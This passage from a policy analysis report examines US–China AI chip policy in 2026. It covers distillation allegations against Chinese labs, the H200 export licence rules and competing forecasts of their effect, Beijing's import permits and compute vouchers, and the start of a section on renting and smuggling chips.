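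Moonshot did not respond when reporters asked about that accusation. DeepSeek answered similar charges in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It said that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on another model's outputs, but that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Anthropic did not name Zhipu in February. *GLM-5* reports that Zhipu used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to choose practice problems, keeping those that its own older model usually failed and the American models could solve. This provides much less help than copying the solutions would, though it still relies on a stronger model.

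Distillation could save a lot of compute if used at the right point. A model learning to solve a hard problem by trial and error may need hundreds of attempts before it succeeds, and a worked solution from a better model makes most of those attempts unnecessary. Distillation also spares researchers some of the experiments needed to find out what good training data look like.

But distillation can't replace the main training run. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million alleged exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 34 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of K2's training data. The timing also weakens the stronger version of the charge. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training.

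Distillation is also unlikely to explain GLM-5.3's progress in hacking, because the public versions of leading American models have safeguards meant to block such work. But it may well help explain why Chinese models lag by fewer months than the firms' chip supply would suggest, particularly in coding and other office tasks. Nobody outside the firms knows how many months it accounts for.

For export policy, distillation and chips are better seen as complements than as substitutes. A firm that has copied another model's answers still needs a large base model to train on them, chips for reinforcement learning, and more chips to serve its users. Moonshot allegedly took all it wanted from Claude and still had to turn away customers. With more chips, a firm could get more out of the same copied data.

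## The H200 licences: how much computing power they would add

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. He offered other American chip companies similar terms, according to *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, a set of expert responses from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recounts that in July Washington had already asked for 15% of the revenue from the H20. But the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The announcement gave most Chinese laboratories their first prospect since 2023 of legally buying a chip well suited to training large models.

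### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse licences for such chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for chips that were already on sale in the United States and have a total processing performance (TPP, the regulators' measure of speed) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

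The exporter must also certify several things:

- Volume: sales of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its sales to customers in the United States, counted in processing power.
- American supply: the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- Customers: the chips are not for military use, and the buyer will screen anyone who rents them remotely. Firms on the Entity List may neither buy the chips nor rent them, which rules out Zhipu.
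- Testing: an independent American laboratory will check samples from every shipment, inside the United States.

The volume cap is based on all sales since the chip's launch, not one year's, so it will hardly grow once American customers switch from H200s to newer chips.

The BIS rule does not mention the 25% payment, but its testing requirement lets the government collect it. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, and the government charges a 25% import duty when they arrive (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). Routing the chips through the United States probably also has a legal purpose, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

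One licence condition could affect whether Chinese firms release open-weight models. A cloud company that buys the chips must not transfer model weights trained on them to any user the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone, so the condition, read literally, would stop Alibaba from training an open-weight Qwen model on H200s in its cloud. BIS may not have intended this, since the rule does not mention open models.

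McGuire argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that a strict reading of the conditions would block most or all exports, while a loose one would address none of the worries behind the controls. For example, a strict reading of the supply condition would block almost any H200 made for China, because fast memory is scarce worldwide and the memory in that chip could have gone into one for an American customer. But the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that an exporter had knowingly certified something false.

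### Three forecasts

Before any H200s had arrived, three groups of analysts estimated how much difference they would make. Their estimates are hard to compare because each group assumed a different number of chips and measured the effect differently.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calculates from American sales of slightly under two million H200s and equivalent AMD chips that the cap would allow about 890,000 to go to China. IAPS estimates that these would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. It also calculates that 280,000 H200s would bring DeepSeek's computing power level with that of Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, in March 2026.

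McGuire reached a similar cap of about one million H200s, and perhaps another million H100s. The underlying figure of around two million H200s sold in the United States is an estimate, which *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* attributes to the Center for a New American Security, another think tank.

In December, before the cap existed, McGuire considered sales of three million H200s to China in 2026. Those chips would have been about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced, whereas China had supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. In CFR's collection, McGuire says that three million chips would "at least triple" the computing power China could add that year. That is correct if Huawei makes two million Ascends, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, as in McGuire's high scenario. By rated speed, those Ascends equal about 1.3 million H200s, so adding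 three million H200s would give China 3.3 times as much new computing power.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) instead compared how much AI computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. The lower figure is based on 8-bit speeds and the higher one on the 4-bit speeds that only newer American chips offer. With unlimited H200 exports, the US advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

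That last range combines two assumptions about arithmetic with several about Chinese demand. The American advantage is 6.7 to 2.1 times if American firms make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, and 4.0 to 1.3 times (1.2 in IFP's summary) if they stay with 8-bit. For the advantage to fall from 21 to 1.3 with American supply unchanged, China would have to import about 15 times as much computing power as it produced. IFP's scenarios involve somewhat smaller imports, because IFP assumes that making Hoppers for China would reduce the number of Blackwells made for Americans. The scenarios also include some Blackwells smuggled into China, which the starting figures of 21 and 49 leave out, so licensed H200s account for only part of the fall.

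### The baseline problem

The 250% figure depends heavily on how many chips Huawei makes. If 890,000 H200s add 250%, China would otherwise have added the equivalent of only about 360,000 H200s in 2026. McGuire's January forecast implies a similar baseline of about 400,000, less than a third of the 1.3 million in the December scenario. McGuire chose a high number in December to avoid exaggerating the effect of exports.

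Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output falls between these baselines, at 1.5 million chips. On paper, these equal 880,000 H100s, which have the same processing speed as H200s. By that estimate, exports at IAPS's cap would have added about as much computing power as Huawei's chips, an increase of roughly 100%, well below 250%. If Ascends deliver about three-quarters of their rated performance relative to Nvidia's chips, as DeepSeek's tests of the 910C imply, the increase would be about 135%. Counting other Chinese chips, such as Alibaba's, would make the increase smaller.

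Sales were far below all the forecasts. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "trivial" quantity of H200s had been shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reported that deliveries were negligible, although more buyers had been licensed.

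Sales were no longer "trivial" by the autumn. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or fewer if the total includes other equipment. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had none in its forecast, but she did not explain why.

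Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 more H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Those would be worth about $18 billion, over seven times the sales Nvidia reported. Nvidia may not have booked most of them as sales yet, or the count may be too high.

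The table compares these volumes on one scale, using Epoch AI's estimates of 880,000 H100 equivalents from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia in 2026.

| Volume | H200s | Increase over Huawei's output | Nvidia's output relative to Huawei's plus the H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 0 | none | 26 times |
| Reported sales, August to October 2026 | about 80,000 | 9% | 24 times |
| Stock in Hong Kong, if delivered | 600,000 | 68% | 16 times |
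| IAPS's cap | 890,000 | 101% | 13 times |
| McGuire's December scenario | 3,000,000 | 341% | 6 times |

The last column is only a rough guide to the American advantage, because Nvidia sells all over the world, other American companies make AI chips, and Chinese firms also rent and smuggle Nvidia hardware. But the table shows that most of the difference between the forecasts comes from the number of chips, and that actual sales were too small to change the balance between the two countries much.

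### What 100,000 H200s could do

The effect on a single firm could be much larger. Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each one's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Suppose one firm received all 100,000 and used them for a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly smaller than the estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The H200's rated 16-bit speed is 989 TFLOPS. At 35% of that, the run would take

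$$\frac{9 \times 10^{24}}{100{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.35} \approx 260{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about three days. DeepSeek's old cluster of 2,048 H800s would need about five months. (The calculation uses the 16-bit speed because DeepSeek's V3 run reached 35% of that peak. A firm that reached 35% of the 8-bit peak would finish in a day and a half.) Keeping 100,000 chips synchronized is harder than keeping 2,048, so the real run would probably be slower, but even a week would be a small part of the chips' working life.

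A firm would not buy 100,000 chips just to finish one run in three days. Over a year they could do about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 120 such runs. One hypothetical way to divide the year's capacity would be:

| Use | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 50% | about 400 million users a month |
| Experiments | 20% | about 2,400 trial runs, each 1% of the size of the 9 × 10²⁴ run |
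| Reinforcement learning | 20% | over 8 billion graded attempts of 20,000 tokens each |
| Final training run | 10% | one run 12 times as large |

The first row halves IAPS's estimate that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. The third row assumes a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, and chips that are a tenth as efficient at generating the attempts as at training on them.

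The final run gets the smallest share in this example but still grows twelvefold. If the firm increased parameters and training tokens by the same factor, each would grow about 3.5-fold, to roughly 170 billion active parameters and 115 trillion tokens. The firm might not have that much good text. The larger model would also need 3.5 times as much arithmetic for each token it generated, which would take up some of the capacity set aside for users.

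The experiments would probably matter more than any single run, because a laboratory that can run 2,400 medium-sized trials can test ideas that one with less computing power has to guess about. Reinforcement learning would soon hit a different limit, because few firms have enough good problems, or reliable ways of grading answers, for billions of attempts.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). One version of this argument is about software. A laboratory with Nvidia chips writes its code for Nvidia's CUDA, and must rewrite and retest much of it to move to Huawei's Ascend chips. Each laboratory that moves finds bugs and writes missing tools, which makes the move easier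 for the next one. Selling H200s would therefore keep engineers on CUDA, slow the improvement of Huawei's software and leave China dependent on a product that Washington could withdraw.

The first part of this is plausible. DeepSeek's failed training run in 2025 suggests that switching is difficult, and the Ascend software that DeepSeek published in September 2026 should help other firms. Even the Institute for Progress, which opposes the sales, concedes that a complete ban might lead Beijing to direct Huawei's chips to expert laboratories, which would improve the software faster than other users would. Beijing seems to accept the premise too. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who says that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives".

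Dependence on Nvidia gives Washington leverage over Beijing only if Washington might cut off the supply, and that possibility gives Beijing a good reason to avoid the dependence. Washington's reversals over the H20 had already made that risk obvious. The software argument might have held if supply had been steady from 2022 onward, but by 2026 Chinese firms had strong reasons to support Ascend whether or not they could buy H200s.

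H200 sales would take few customers from Huawei while it can sell everything it makes. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up with demand. This weakens the related claim that H200 sales would take customers and money from Huawei. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that the American ban had been doing what China wanted. Competition from H200s might still force Huawei to lower its prices, and would matter more if Chinese factories eventually caught up with demand.

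Revenue is a weaker reason for the licences than it sounds. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales was about 2% of the $108 billion it had forecast for that quarter, a forecast that excluded data-centre computing sales in China. The government's 25% share would be about $600 million. Sales at IAPS's cap would be worth about $27 billion, a large sum even for Nvidia. However, H200s and Blackwells use the same kind of memory and similar packaging, so when memory and packaging are scarce, some of those H200 sales would replace sales of newer chips to other customers.

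ITIF also points out that the H200 is not America's best chip. IFP replies that a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, and it estimates the extra cost of matching an American training cluster at around 50%. It takes 2.25 H200 servers to match the 8-bit speed of one B300 server. At late-2025 rental prices, those cost 1.23 times as much. They also need 2.25 times as much networking and 1.52 times as much power. IFP assumes that servers make up 71% of a cluster's cost, networking 19% and energy 10%, so the relative cost is

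$$0.71 \times 1.23 + 0.19 \times 2.25 + 0.10 \times 1.52 \approx 1.45$$

and extra layers of network switches could bring it close to 1.5.

IFP also disputes Nvidia's claim that Blackwell is 30 times better at inference. About a factor of 2 comes from comparing 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, 3.5 from choosing a task that suits Blackwell's larger networks, and 2.5 from ignoring the H200's lower price. Removing these factors leaves Blackwell with an advantage of 1.7 times. The networking adjustment favours the H200 because it relies on a large networked system that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Industry experts told IFP that the penalty for running large mixture-of-experts models on ordinary H200 servers would be a factor of 2.5 to 5.

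IFP was probably right that the H200 was still a valuable chip in December 2025, when Hopper chips powered most of the largest known clusters. ITIF's point gets stronger each year as American firms move to Rubin chips and adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

### The case against

Opponents of the sales start from the premise that Chinese AI lacks chips more than anything else. CFR's experts cite DeepSeek's founder and China's premier, who have both said so publicly. Alibaba's unmet orders and DeepSeek's limited service for V4-Pro are further evidence. The premise is well supported, although distillation and more efficient designs have kept the gap between models smaller than the gap in chips.

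The next premise is that H200s would add to China's supply instead of replacing Ascends. Huawei's shortage supports this too, at least for the next year or two. The shortage also weakens the claim that H200 sales would slow Huawei.

It is less certain that the extra chips would let Chinese models catch up. At IAPS's cap, Nvidia would still produce about 13 times as much computing power as Huawei and the imported H200s combined. But the best Chinese model comes from a single laboratory, and 100,000 H200s would give DeepSeek almost 50 times as many chips as it used for V3. A firm could therefore narrow the gap between its best model and the best American one while the United States kept a large lead in total computing power. That lead would matter more for how many people and businesses could use AI than for how capable the best models were.

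Some opponents worry about competition outside China. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that executives at leading American laboratories expected H200s to bring new competition from companies such as Alibaba. The January rule partly addresses this, because BIS still refuses by default to license chips for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. McGuire replies that Chinese firms could use the H200s at home and send Chinese chips abroad. That is possible, but Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so doing this would probably take far more H200s than have arrived so far.

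McGuire also fears the precedent. McGuire estimates that applying the 50% formula to Blackwell could allow 2.5 million GB300s into China in 2027 and increase the computing power China installs that year by over 1,000%. The current rule's speed limits exclude Blackwell, so a future administration would have to write a new rule to allow this. The remaining major objection, that nobody can reliably keep the chips away from the Chinese military, applies even to small shipments.

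### What 2026 did to both cases

McGuire expected Huawei to make between one and two million chips in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is the midpoint of that range. McGuire and IFP also expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the launch of its 960DT forward to the first quarter of that year, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If Huawei keeps to that date, the H200's advantage over the best Chinese chip will end about nine months earlier than they expected, though only for customers who can get a 960DT.

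ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. This is likely true, but it is weak evidence that customers prefer Ascends, because Nvidia could deliver so few chips.

More surprisingly, Beijing turned down most of the chips. Chinese companies wanted them, and had reportedly ordered two million by January. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That explanation looks less likely now that Beijing has held back the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast, although it may still have hoped for Blackwell. Brookings argues, more plausibly, that Beijing accepts weaker models for now in order to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off. Brookings also said in June that American companies had no market share left in China and no prospect of regaining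 their old position. The first claim was too sweeping, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hoppers there within months.

Beijing therefore limited sales more than Washington did. Ten American allowances of up to 100,000 chips each total about a million, slightly more than IAPS's cap. If Beijing had let Chinese firms import chips up to that cap, they could have had about 810,000 more H200s than they seem to have received. Those chips would have added nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in the whole year.

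## Beijing's purchase permits: how the state decides which firms get chips

A Chinese firm that wants H200s needs an export licence from Washington and Beijing's permission to bring the chips into the mainland. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, reportedly rules on each purchase separately. Officials can therefore favour one firm over another, and a firm's ties to the state might affect how many chips it gets.

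Most of what outsiders know about these permits comes from a few people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Neither the NDRC nor the industry ministry answered Reuters' questions in November 2026. The evidence that few chips have arrived is firmer, because Nvidia and American officials have said so on the record.

### From 400,000 chips to batches of 10,000

Early in 2026 Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) to buy 400,000 H200s, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese commentary. But the terms were restrictive, and the firms did not use the approvals to place orders. On 24 February a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). This was partly because the US State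 Department had held up licences that month while it pressed for tighter rules.

By May the US Commerce Department had licensed the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Yet Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that month that the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China and was unsure whether Beijing would allow any imports.

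Beijing eased its restrictions slightly in July, according to The Information, which reported that officials had told firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) notes that the report relied on two unidentified people and that the total might stay below 200,000. That is less than half of what Chinese AI firms had requested for the year, according to *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites a separate unnamed source for Alibaba's inclusion. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published Feng's article, so the source may have been well informed but not neutral.

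The first sizeable deliveries followed in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to two unnamed people cited in a Financial Times report, which is summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and three people told Reuters that small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries. But about 600,000 more were still waiting in Hong Kong, and later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

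Some of the roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia sold to China from August to October may also still be in Hong Kong. So the mainland probably had between 20,000 and 80,000 licensed H200s at the start of December 2026, plus an unknown number from intermediaries.

A batch of 10,000 H200s is small for a country but useful to a single laboratory, since it is nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Running at 35% of their rated 16-bit speed, the chips could finish a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly smaller than V4-Pro's, in about a month.

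Beijing also seems to want a say in purchases of weaker chips. In September the industry ministry asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which again cites two people who spoke to The Information. The chip is made for professional computers and complies with American export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the chips, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The orders indicate strong demand, but they may end as the H200 orders did if Beijing withholds approval.

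### What officials reportedly asked for

A firm that applies for H200s must state how many it needs and why. According to Feng, it must also explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Citing The Information, 권 writes that firms may use the H200s only for training and must give Chinese chips priority for inference. 권 adds from the same report that firms may process only publicly available data on the H200s, which excludes sensitive material such as information about Chinese customers.

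Training and inference are harder to separate than the condition implies. In reinforcement learning, a model generates the attempts it learns from, which is technically inference, although the purpose is training. An H200 server can also train a model in the morning and answer users in the afternoon, and none of these reports explains how officials would notice.

The data condition might hurt firms more if officials enforced it, because firms learn a lot from how people use their chatbots and could not use their best chips to train on those conversations.

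Beijing also wants firms to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, to help Chinese chipmakers grow. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. This option is of limited use because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware points out. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

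The location rule makes more sense as a way to limit how much of the mainland's computing capacity depends on Nvidia, or to delay the decision, than as a way to protect Huawei. An H200 in Hong Kong could serve users in Shanghai over the internet and compete with Huawei's Ascend chips as well as one in Shenzhen could.

Officials also considered protecting domestic chipmakers more directly. Two people who attended meetings with regulators told The Information that firms might have to show they were also buying Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend or Cambricon's Siyuan, according to an earlier Tom's Hardware article. Wang and Delach describe the idea as a quota of domestic chips attached to every H200 order. It is unclear whether Beijing ever adopted it. Reserving inference for Chinese chips would also push firms to buy them, since any firm with many users needs a lot of chips for inference.

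### Speed or self-reliance

Chinese commentators have argued openly about whether to buy H200s. Those in favour say Chinese firms have the engineers and customers but not enough computing power, so they train models more slowly and can serve fewer people. The financial newspaper Securities Times reported that chips like the H100 and H200 are still better suited to heavy training work. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told Feng's newspaper that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term.

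Wang and Delach also cite a July 2025 interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, for the claim that the "China-eligible H200" could not meet the needs of trillion-parameter models. The chip in question must have been the H20, because the United States still barred the H200 then. The interview is therefore evidence of a shortage of good training chips, but not that H200s would be too weak.

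The commentators who want to refuse the chips give four main reasons:

- Dependence. Firms that had planned around the H20 had to change course when Washington halted its sale in 2025. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in December that a temporary loosening could not repair the damage to trust.
- Lost customers. Chinese chipmakers need large orders and feedback from users, and imports might take both away.
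- Security. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track or disable it. Nvidia denied that there were any.
- Software. Engineers who build on Nvidia's CUDA would find it more expensive to switch to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, later.

Dependence seems the best of these reasons. Chinese firms have seen two Nvidia products come and go within two years, and Nvidia has not explained the latest halt. The argument about lost customers is weak while Huawei can sell everything it makes, although losing feedback from the best laboratories would still hurt. The security claim is hard to judge because Beijing has published no proof, but it isn't absurd, since American lawmakers proposed in May 2025 to require location tracking in exported AI chips. The software argument against buying the chips is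 the same one Jensen Huang made for selling them.

The reported permits look like a compromise between the two camps. Firms could use American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while Huawei and its rivals kept the larger market for inference. The cap limits dependence on American chips, and the rule on data addresses part of the security concern. But the permits do little to reduce dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, because training code is the hardest to move off it.

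This debate took place largely in party- or state-controlled newspapers, so it is better evidence of what officials were willing to consider than of what Chinese engineers think. The firms' chip orders are a clearer sign of their view.

### Vouchers and state data centres

Permits are one of several ways the state affects who gets computing power. Cities also give out vouchers that pay for renting chips. Nye and Sun (2026) report in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* that Shenzhen distributed nearly 200 million yuan of "training-power vouchers" to more than 40 AI and robotics firms in March 2025, up to 10 million yuan each.

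At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, 10 million yuan buys about 700,000 chip-hours. That is enough to run 80 chips for a year, or a quarter of what V3 needed. It would help a start-up with 30 employees a lot but make little difference to a laboratory that trains frontier models.

Shanghai's vouchers cover up to 100% of the rent for firms that qualify. Nye and Sun put the totals at 6 billion yuan for compute, 3 billion for the use of models and 1 billion for data. These figures are probably ten times too high, because the whole programme appears to have totalled 1 billion yuan, with 600 million for compute. The compute vouchers would then equal about 0.5% of the roughly 127 billion yuan a year that Alibaba plans to spend, on average, on cloud and AI infrastructure.

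The eligible fields include AI chips, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and AI for science, all national priorities. A firm that wants free computing power therefore has a reason to work on them. Nye and Sun give no indication that a firm must also change what its chatbot says or supply the police.

The state also influences data centres. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a report by the Berlin think tank MERICS, describes a national project that began in 2021 to connect China's computing centres. Peng Cheng Lab, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up, works with Huawei to run one part of the project, the China Computing Net. This network combines different kinds of chips and shares out their capacity like a public utility. By March 2023, more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres. Some of the money spent on these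 centres was probably wasted, and the head of the National Data Administration warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction.

State data centres increasingly have to use Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reported that in August 2025 regulators steered state-backed bodies and infrastructure projects away from the H20, which led to many cancelled contracts. Chinese AI chips are also now on official procurement lists. Extra H200s would therefore go mainly to private companies, while start-ups that rely on state data centres would increasingly use Ascends or other domestic hardware.

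### Would foreign chips loosen the state's hold?

Nye and Sun call the behaviour of Chinese technology firms "proactive alignment". By this they mean that firms adapt their business to state goals before anyone orders them to, mainly because the state controls resources they need. If that is right, export controls could backfire politically. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A firm that cannot buy enough good chips must get computing power from the state.
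2. The state favours firms that follow its priorities.
3. Such a firm therefore follows those priorities more closely than it otherwise would.
4. Foreign chips would give it computing power that the state does not control, so supplying them would loosen the tie.

The first step holds for small firms but not for most of the developers that matter here. Alibaba builds its own data centres. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, put 1.2 billion yuan into computing in 2019 and 2021 and acquired roughly 10,000 advanced chips before the controls began. Nye and Sun present these purchases as an example of alignment with the state, but they seem closer to the opposite, since the chips allowed DeepSeek to manage without state compute or state money for years. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek more dependent later, but because it needed investors rather than because it relied on state compute.

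The second step is well supported for the vouchers, which go to favoured fields.

I'm less convinced by the third.

In most of Nye and Sun's examples, what the firms did was also good business. Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan investment a week after Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025, but its customers wanted more capacity and American cloud companies were spending even more. Zhipu moved toward Ascend after the Entity List cut off its legal supply, so it was hardly acting before it had to. Nye and Sun also repeat the doubtful claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascends.

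The H200 is a better test of Nye and Sun's conclusion that alignment comes before profit, because here the two conflicted. Beijing wanted firms to rely on Chinese chips, so firms that put alignment first should have shown little interest in the H200. Instead, suppliers asked Washington for permission to send Chinese companies more than 3.4 million chips, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026). The firms seem to have mostly obeyed once Beijing refused, but this is ordinary compliance and doesn't show that they put alignment before profit.

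The fourth step fails for licensed H200s, because they also need Beijing's permission. It could still hold for chips that a firm uses without that permission.

### Or give it another favour to grant?

The opposite argument starts from the permits:

1. Firms cannot import large numbers of H200s without Beijing's approval.
2. Officials can approve one firm and refuse another.
3. Approval is worth a lot of money.
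4. Officials can ask for something in return, so each chip that Washington licenses gives Beijing another favour to grant.

The stock in Hong Kong is strong evidence for the first step, although the figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people. The evidence for the second step is the reports of case-by-case approval, and the uneven deliveries are consistent with it.

Mainland prices suggest what a permit is worth. By late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times as much as a year earlier, one person told Reuters in the article that AsiaOne carried. If a firm with a permit could still pay the old price, it would save about 4 million yuan per server, or 500,000 yuan per chip. On 10,000 chips that comes to 5 billion yuan, 25 times the value of all Shenzhen's vouchers. The true saving is probably smaller, because buying 10,000 chips on the unofficial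 market would raise the price further, and a firm might go without instead. Even a fifth of that sum, 1 billion yuan, would be a large favour.

In return, officials reportedly made almost entirely industrial demands: the use of Chinese chips for inference, a reason for not buying Chinese chips for training, and storage outside the mainland. The data rule concerned security. None of these reports mentions a demand about how models answer political questions or about work for the army or police. Officials may have made such demands privately, but they had little need to use H200 permits to control chatbots, which already require official approval before release.

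The second argument fits the H200 better than the first, at least for industrial compliance. But a permit is valuable because chips are scarce, so if Beijing let in all 600,000, the unofficial price would fall and the next permit would be worth less. Beijing gains the most influence over firms when Washington licenses many chips and Beijing admits few, which is roughly what happened in 2026. Under a complete American ban, Beijing would have no legal H200 imports to approve.

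### Were firms with closer ties served first?

The table combines the American licence figures, which include AMD chips, with the press reports about Beijing's permits.

| Firm | Chips requested from Washington | Chips Washington approved by May | Named in July as allowed to buy | H200s reportedly received by August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | not given | not given | yes | about 10,000 |
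| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | no | about 10,000 |
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 | yes | none reported |
| DeepSeek | not given | not given | yes | none reported |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | no | none reported |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | no | none reported |

Alibaba and others may be among the "several" companies that had received chips by November. Alibaba's low approval rate in Washington is also hard to interpret. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies cannot explain it alone, because Tencent is also on the list and was approved for everything suppliers requested. Several suppliers may have applied to meet the same demand from Alibaba, in which case the requests would count that demand more than once.

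State ownership does not predict the order of deliveries. DeepSeek had given China's national AI fund voting rights in June, but no report names DeepSeek among the first recipients. Reuters reported in August 2021 that a state investor had taken a 1% stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. But Alibaba has a similar arrangement at one of its media subsidiaries, so the state's stake does not explain why ByteDance received chips first.

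Size is a simpler explanation. ByteDance and Tencent run some of the most popular apps in China, have large AI teams and can put 10,000 chips to work quickly. Officials who wanted to relieve the training shortage with few imports might well start with them. But only two recipients have been named, both by the same two anonymous people, so other explanations are possible, including better lobbying or an earlier application.

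The bodies closest to the state may get the fewest American chips, because Beijing has pushed state-backed projects and data centres toward Chinese chips while allowing private companies to apply for H200s. If this policy continues, additional H200s would go first to firms such as ByteDance and Tencent. State bodies would benefit mainly by using those firms' models or the Chinese chips those firms no longer needed.

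## Rented and smuggled chips, and the American rule of November 2026

Chinese developers can also get Nvidia chips without a purchase permit from Beijing, by renting them in another country or buying ones smuggled into the mainland. Both routes have probably supplied more computing power than the licensed H200s have so far. In November 2026 the United States moved to close most of the rental route and began requiring licences for chips going to five countries it considers likely stops for smugglers.

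### Renting chips abroad

Suppose a company in Singapore buys Nvidia servers and installs them in Malaysia, and a developer in Beijing rents 2,000 of the chips. The developer's engineers can upload their training data, start the run from Beijing and download the finished model without the chips ever entering China.

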